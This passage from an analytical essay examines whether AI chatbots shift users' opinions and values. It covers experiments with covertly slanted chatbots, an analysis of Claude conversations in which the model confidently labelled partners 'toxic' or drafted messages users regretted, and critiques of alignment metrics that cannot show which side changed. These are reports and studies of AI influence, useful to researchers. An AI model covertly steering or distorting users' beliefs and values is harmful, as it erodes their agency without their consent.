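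The comparison in the table is slightly biased against the covert arguments, because the researchers measured the effect of the open conversation immediately. Some shifts do last for weeks. Earlier in the same project, people discussed social media with a chatbot instructed to be positive about it. Their opinions shifted by 0.17 standard deviations, and a shift of 0.10 standard deviations remained three weeks later.

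Users of the slanted chatbot were slightly more likely to say it was biased or trying to persuade them, by about 0.1 points on a five-point scale. They were also slightly less willing to recommend it or keep using it, so a company that slanted its chatbot more heavily might lose customers. Velez and colleagues compare the covert effect to that of a campaign advert. The comparison is useful because none of the experiments so far included a human persuader.

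The results are reassuring about one kind of secret instruction on one policy, but they provide much less evidence about value change as a by-product of ordinary use. Everyone in the experiment used a chatbot for three months, so an influence that all chatbots share would have affected every group equally and not shown up in the comparison. Detecting it would require a group that didn't use AI, and questions about values at the beginning and end.

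### Looking for distorted values in real conversations

Another approach is to examine what people already do with AI. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) analysed 1.5 million conversations with Claude from one week in December 2025. Two of the four researchers work at Anthropic, which makes Claude. To protect privacy, the researchers had Claude models rate the conversations, after checking that the models' ratings were usually close to people's.

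The researchers looked for distortions of belief, value judgement and action. In their example, a woman is deciding whether to support a development that would clear a forest. An AI might distort her beliefs by convincing her that the forest is scrubland, her value judgements by pressuring her to put economic needs above the environment, or her actions by drafting a public comment for her that doesn't reflect her position.

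Most of the analysis concerns potential distortion, because a transcript rarely shows what someone values. A conversation has the potential to distort a user's value judgements if she relies on the AI to settle moral questions, for example by repeatedly asking whether she was wrong and accepting its answer.

| Kind of distortion | Severe potential | Signs that it happened |
|---|---|---|
| Beliefs | 0.076% of conversations | 0.048% |
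| Value judgements | Between 0.01% and 0.1% | None found |
| Actions | Between 0.01% and 0.1% | 0.018% |

These shares are small, but at 100 million conversations a day, 0.076% would be 76,000 conversations. About 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential for at least one kind of distortion, compared with under 1% of those about software development. In some conversations, Claude confidently labelled users' partners "toxic" or "narcissistic". In others, people sent messages that Claude had written for them and regretted it. One recorded reaction was "it wasn't me".

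The last column shows no distorted value judgements, but this is weak evidence that none occurred. The method relied on people showing within the same conversation that something had gone wrong, usually by expressing regret. Someone whose values had changed, like the hiring manager, would have no reason to regret following them. Sharma and colleagues make a similar point, comparing such cases to people who lose themselves in a relationship and realise it only years later.

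They also studied over 500,000 conversations that users had rated. Conversations with moderate or severe potential for any of the three kinds of distortion received a higher share of thumbs-up ratings than average. So did conversations in which users had apparently adopted false beliefs. Ratings were lower than average only where there were signs of distorted value judgements or actions, probably because those signs often included regret from users who had noticed the distortion.

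Developers can train AI on such ratings, so the researchers also tested a model that scores answers during training. They gave it 360 prompts designed to invite distortion, with up to 32 answers to each. Choosing the answers it scored highest did not much change how often distortion occurred.

### Does knowing about the influence protect people?

Williams-Ceci's second experiment suggests that understanding AI may not protect people from its influence. The researchers warned two groups of participants that the assistant was biased, one before writing and the other right afterwards. Both groups' opinions shifted as much as those of participants who got no warning.

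Warnings have worked better against chatbots that argue openly. In *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion*, Orchinik and Rand (2026) told people that developers and others can instruct a chatbot to persuade, and that it may present information selectively. Across two experiments with 3,208 Americans, this warning roughly halved the change in participants' political views. It didn't significantly reduce their trust in AI generally.

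In *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities*, DiGiuseppe and Robison (2026) had 2,144 participants discuss an economic question with GPT-4.1. Some first read that it was biased against their political party. The strongest version of this message reduced persuasion by 28%, and people who read it also wrote more and argued more.

That may be why a warning is less useful with a writing assistant. Users can argue back when a chatbot argues with them, but a writing assistant finishes their sentences while they are still deciding what to say. This explanation is untested, and the experiments also differed in their topics and the wording of their warnings.

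More detailed knowledge of AI may help too, though it's unclear why. *Train Yourself as an LLM* (2026) describes a 15-minute exercise in which people play the part of a language model during its training. The exercise made them harder for AI to persuade and raised their scores on an AI literacy questionnaire. But people with higher literacy scores weren't significantly harder to persuade, so the exercise doesn't seem to have worked by increasing the knowledge the questionnaire measured.

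People can resist persuasion without judging it well. In DiGiuseppe and Robison's experiment, the chatbot tried to correct beliefs that most academic economists reject, such as that tax cuts pay for themselves. Among people who had held such a belief strongly, 34% gave it up after an ordinary conversation, but only 22% did so after the strongest message about bias. The message made them less likely to accept a correction, much as Colin's habit of rejecting some of the AI's answers led him to be wrong about invoices.

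## Where frameworks let human values move without saying so

If using AI can shift people's opinions, and perhaps their values, anyone who makes human values the goal of alignment should specify whether those values may change. Zeng and colleagues think they should change. Most other writers on bidirectional alignment neither ask people to change their values nor rule it out. Values could then change without anyone having proposed it, through a call to "adapt" without specifying what should adapt, through plans to recalibrate people's acceptance of AI, or through a score that measures only how close people and AI have become.

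### Adapting, with no object

In the 2024 review, Shen and colleagues set out three challenges for future research, each with one task for the AI side and one for the human side. For co-evolution, the human task is to "adapt humans and society to the latest AI advancements". The phrase doesn't specify what should change and what should stay the same, so it could mean changing people's skills, their laws or their values.

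The text under the heading covers interfaces that let people ask an AI to justify an answer step by step, ways for groups to check outputs together, and learning from AI that is better at a task than its users. All of these change what people know or can do. The final paragraph, which calls for research on AI's effects, is less specific about what would change. Shen and colleagues don't propose changing anyone's values there, but they don't exclude values from what people might adapt.

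Shen and colleagues limit adaptation to the "cognitive and behavioral", but this still allows human values to change. The review follows Schwartz in calling a value a kind of belief, and a change of belief is a cognitive change. Their 2025 version adds "societal" adaptation, which could include shared norms.

The matching task on the AI side is to "co-evolve AI with changes in humans and society". AI would then follow people's values while people adapt to AI, and this mutual adjustment can shift those values in a direction that no one chose.

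A programme called reverse alignment, launched in 2026, is more specific about what would change. *On Reverse Alignment*, a blog post from RadicalxChange, an organisation that works on democratic and economic reform, describes a coalition of 27 experts, including the economist Glen Weyl. They want to redesign "institutions, norms, skills and governance frameworks". Their ideas include staff directories organised by skill instead of job title, payments to people whose data train AI, and credentials that workers can take from job to job.

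The word "norms" still covers very different things, such as paying for data and what people owe their parents. RadicalxChange's post also moves quickly from description to advice. It concludes that if institutions take the shape of their era's tools, today's tools "already show us the shape to build toward". That would make AI a standard for institutions, which doesn't follow from the history. Some people at the group's August discussion wanted to organise politically without depending on advanced computing.

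### Recalibrating acceptance

Among society's reactions to AI, Shen and colleagues include efforts to "re-calibrate societal acceptance, and manage potential backlash".

People can calibrate their trust in a system by comparing it with the system's record. They can't calibrate their acceptance in the same way, because acceptance depends partly on what they value. For example, a woman might object to companion robots in her mother's care home because she mistakenly believes they injure residents, which evidence can correct. But she might instead object because she believes old people deserve human company. She may be wrong about that too, but accident records couldn't show it.

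A survey of acceptance can't separate these two kinds of objection. Suppose support for face-recognition cameras in a city rises from 30% to 60% in two years. Half of the new supporters have learned that the cameras misidentify fewer people than they had thought, and the other half have stopped minding being watched. Privacy is one of the 69 values the review lists, so for the second group the goal of alignment has changed. Public opinion surveys are among the review's methods for studying AI's effect on society, but a survey of acceptance would record the same 30-point rise whatever the mix of reasons.

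Acceptance could also rise while nothing improves. In their review, Shen and colleagues note that people's reaction to a discriminatory algorithm can depend on whether they see the machine as a social actor that deserves blame. They don't suggest exploiting this, but a company could calm its critics by describing its hiring tool as just a calculator while still rejecting the same applicants.

### Scoring only the gap

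A score for how closely an AI matches people makes sense when only one side can change. One method in the review, "Distribution Difference", compares the distribution of an AI's outputs with that of human data. If the human data stay the same, a smaller difference means that the AI has become more like people. If people can change too, the difference may shrink because they have become more like the AI, and the score doesn't show which side changed.

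Take the chatbot whose career advice ranks salary above time with family. On a ten-point scale, 1 means family first and 10 means career first. A user stands at 2, and the chatbot's advice reflects an 8. The score is

gap = |person's position − AI's position|

which starts at 6. If they meet at 3, the gap is zero. If they meet at 7, the gap is also zero. But the person has moved one point in the first case and five in the second.

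Measuring the gap more often wouldn't help. Suppose one side closes 5% of the gap in each round of contact and the other closes 25%.

| Round | Gap, in both cases | Person's position if the AI moves faster | Person's position if the person moves faster |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 6.0 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| 1 | 4.2 | 2.3 | 3.5 |
| 5 | 1.0 | 2.8 | 6.2 |
| 10 | 0.2 | 3.0 | 6.9 |
| Eventually | 0 | 3 | 7 |

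The gap is identical at every step. If the person closes a share *a* of it each round and the AI a share *b*, they meet at

(*b* × 2 + *a* × 8) / (*a* + *b*)

Where the person and the AI end up depends only on where each starts and how fast each changes, not on which position is wiser. If a company retrains its chatbot once a year and a user talks to it every day, her position may well shift more than the chatbot's.

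A long move isn't necessarily bad. She might have put family first only because her father told her that women shouldn't have careers, and she might be glad to have reached 7. If researchers knew how far she had moved, they would at least have a reason to ask her about it.

The score for BiCA, the system in which an AI and a simulated human learn to navigate a grid together, has this weakness. In *Co-Alignment*, Li and Song (2025) calculate the score by averaging five components.

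| Component | What it measures |
|---|---|
| Mutual predictability | How well models can predict each partner's behaviour |
| Steerability | How much success changes when the shared code changes slightly |
| Representational compatibility | How well the partners' internal representations match |
| Safety under shift | Success, collisions and calibration in unfamiliar conditions |
| Offloading efficiency | Steps and messages needed, compared with a baseline |

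BiCA scored 68.9% and the one-way system 56.5%. None of the score's five components measures which partner changed. A person who developed more machine-like habits would probably be easier to predict, which could raise the score. Li and Song also report a rate of mutual adaptation, but a single figure for the pair can't show how much each one changed.

The BiCA paper could have reported how far each side moved, because training has to track both distances to enforce the two budgets. Publishing them beside the score would show how the movement was divided, at least for behaviour. The experiment didn't involve values, so the distances wouldn't show whether those moved. In a comparison of BiCA variants, looser budgets led to more successes and fewer steps than tight ones. The success rates were low throughout, so this is weak evidence, but it suggests that a developer who cares mainly about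 performance would be tempted to let the human side move further.

### How far the defence goes

None of this shows that Shen and colleagues want AI to change people's values, and much of what they write suggests they don't. They argue that a two-way view puts people "in a position of agency", and they propose training exercises, dashboards with alerts, and tools that let people step in. Under "Selective AI Adoption", they treat turning down an AI tool as a legitimate choice. Much of the review is also descriptive, and calling for research on how AI affects values is not the same as calling for AI to change them.

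The proposal for the 2026 workshop is even stronger on this point. Shen and colleagues want people to "critically engage with" AI systems, and ask how to "uplift and retain human agency" when people and AI work together.

This is a fairly good answer to the worry about "adapt". Given the rest of the review, the heading most likely refers to knowledge and skills. Still, one more sentence, like McKinlay and colleagues' warning about people drifting from their own ideal values, could have made clear that it doesn't include values. Without such a sentence, a company could cite the heading to support a programme strongly opposed to the review's aims.

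The defence is weaker on acceptance, because critical thinking and the freedom to say no belong to individuals, while "backlash" describes the public. If ten thousand residents each think carefully about the cameras and reject them, the result is a backlash, and it isn't obvious why anyone should manage it. In the same passage, Shen and colleagues discuss regulation, monitoring and human oversight, which could turn such objections into changes to the AI, and "manage" may just be a careless word. But they give no standard for recalibrating acceptance, and critical thinking doesn't supply one.

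The defence hardly helps with scoring, because people think critically with the values they have at the time. A user who has drifted to 7 can question the chatbot closely and reject any advice that falls short of a 7. Shen and colleagues also want monitoring tools that learn an AI's normal behaviour and flag departures from it, but they propose no equivalent for noticing when users depart from theirs.

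The workshop's organisers treat measurement as an open problem and want evaluation to cover individuals, communities and society. But one of the wider effects they hope to measure is trust, which can be as ambiguous as acceptance.

### One-way alignment can lose people too

Mainstream work on value alignment also loses sight of people, so going back to aligning only AI may not solve the problem. In *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment*, Smart, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) studied 94 papers to find out what researchers take human values to be. They started with four highly cited papers, mostly about training AI on human feedback, and collected 576 papers from 2016 to 2024 that cited them. They discarded those that mentioned value alignment only in passing, and two team members read each remaining paper.

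| Finding | Share of papers | How often readers agreed on the question |
|---|---|---|
| Doesn't define or describe values | 79% | 75% |
| Uses preferences as a stand-in for values | 82% | 86% |
| Refers to no specific group whose values AI should follow | 91% | At least 80% |
| Treats values as static | 53% | 51% |

The last figure is too unreliable to support a conclusion, since the readers agreed only about half the time. The figure for preferences is more reliable, but it is less surprising than it looks because papers that cite the founding work on training with human feedback were always likely to rely on preferences. The sample also ends in 2024.

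Smart and colleagues conclude that the field is "erasing human inputs". In some of the papers, researchers describe human raters as too slow, expensive or unreliable, even about their own preferences, and have a language model do the rating instead. Smart and colleagues call this trend "alignment without humans".

Leaving people out is a different fault from changing them. Suppose the career chatbot's developers don't ask the user what she values, and instead train it to match a rating model's guess that she stands at 6. The measured gap is zero, although the true gap is 4. Her values haven't moved, but the guess has replaced them as the standard. The two faults combine if a year of the chatbot's advice then moves her to 6. A survey of her real values will find no gap, and the chatbot will wrongly appear to have been aligned all along.

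*Intent-aligned AI systems deplete human agency* (2023) adds a conceptual argument that one-way alignment can harm people even when it works. An AI that does what its users intend may still increasingly influence what they choose, leaving them with less agency. Carroll and colleagues used their model of Bob to show why developers might reward such influence without meaning to.

On some points, the bidirectional framework does better than most of the papers in the sample. Shen and colleagues define values, list them, and want AI to fit the differing values of the groups it affects. When one-way researchers never mention that people might change, they assume the change won't happen but do nothing to prevent it.

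### What a framework could state

This is mostly a reporting problem, and anyone proposing a two-way framework could address it by first stating what should stay fixed. Fixing all of a person's present values would be clear, but it would also rule out changes for the better. *Intent-aligned AI systems deplete human agency* suggests protecting agency instead, since it treats preserving people's agency as a goal separate from carrying out their intentions. Values could then change, as long as people stayed free to question the change, refuse it or reverse it. Someone who thinks nothing should stay fixed could state that too, so readers would know what the framework allows.

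The framework could also require separate figures for each side. For the chatbot, "the person moved 1 point and the AI moved 5" is far more informative than "the gap is zero". Getting these figures requires a record of people's values from before they used the system, and a comparison group that doesn't use it. Researchers would have to publish individual movements as well as averages. If one user moves from 2 to 5 and another from 8 to 5, the average stays at 5, even though both have moved three points and no longer disagree.

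Scores taken only at the beginning and end can miss changes in between. Someone whose score goes from 2 to 9 and back to 3 will appear to have moved one point. In *Align AI to Dynamic Human-AI Workflows*, Chen, Gonzalez and colleagues (2026) argue for looking at the whole trajectory along which human and model behaviour change together, which would reveal the swing. But they also think preferences emerge through interaction, which makes movement hard to measure. A new graduate who has never weighed a career against a family has no starting score, and it would be better to report that she had no settled view than to invent one for her.

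Scores can also stay the same when meanings change. By "family", a woman may mean her parents at 22 and her children at 40, so two identical scores might describe different values. Smart and colleagues favour "thick" accounts of values, which describe them as part of people's lives and communities. Researchers could move towards such accounts by asking people, before and after they use the system, how they would decide a few concrete cases and why. For narrower standards, a written record may be enough. *Data-Prompt Co-Evolution* aims to refine both people's judgements of a model's outputs and the policy behind those judgements. Dated versions of such a policy would show when the standard changed.

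These records also carry a risk, because a file on what someone values and how easily her values have shifted in the past would be useful to a company that wanted to manipulate her. It would be safer for the user to keep the file herself, or for independent researchers to study volunteers.

To find out whether people endorse the change, researchers could show each user the record of how far her values moved, with the best available account of why, and ask whether she approves of the change and its cause. They should also report how many people say no, because average satisfaction with the chatbot could be high even if, say, 35 of the 100 users who moved by more than two points object once they find out.

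A framework also needs to specify what happens to those 35. If nothing happens, the question about endorsement is only another survey. For example, the chatbot's developers could let a user reset its advice to 2, where she started, and ask her again in six months.
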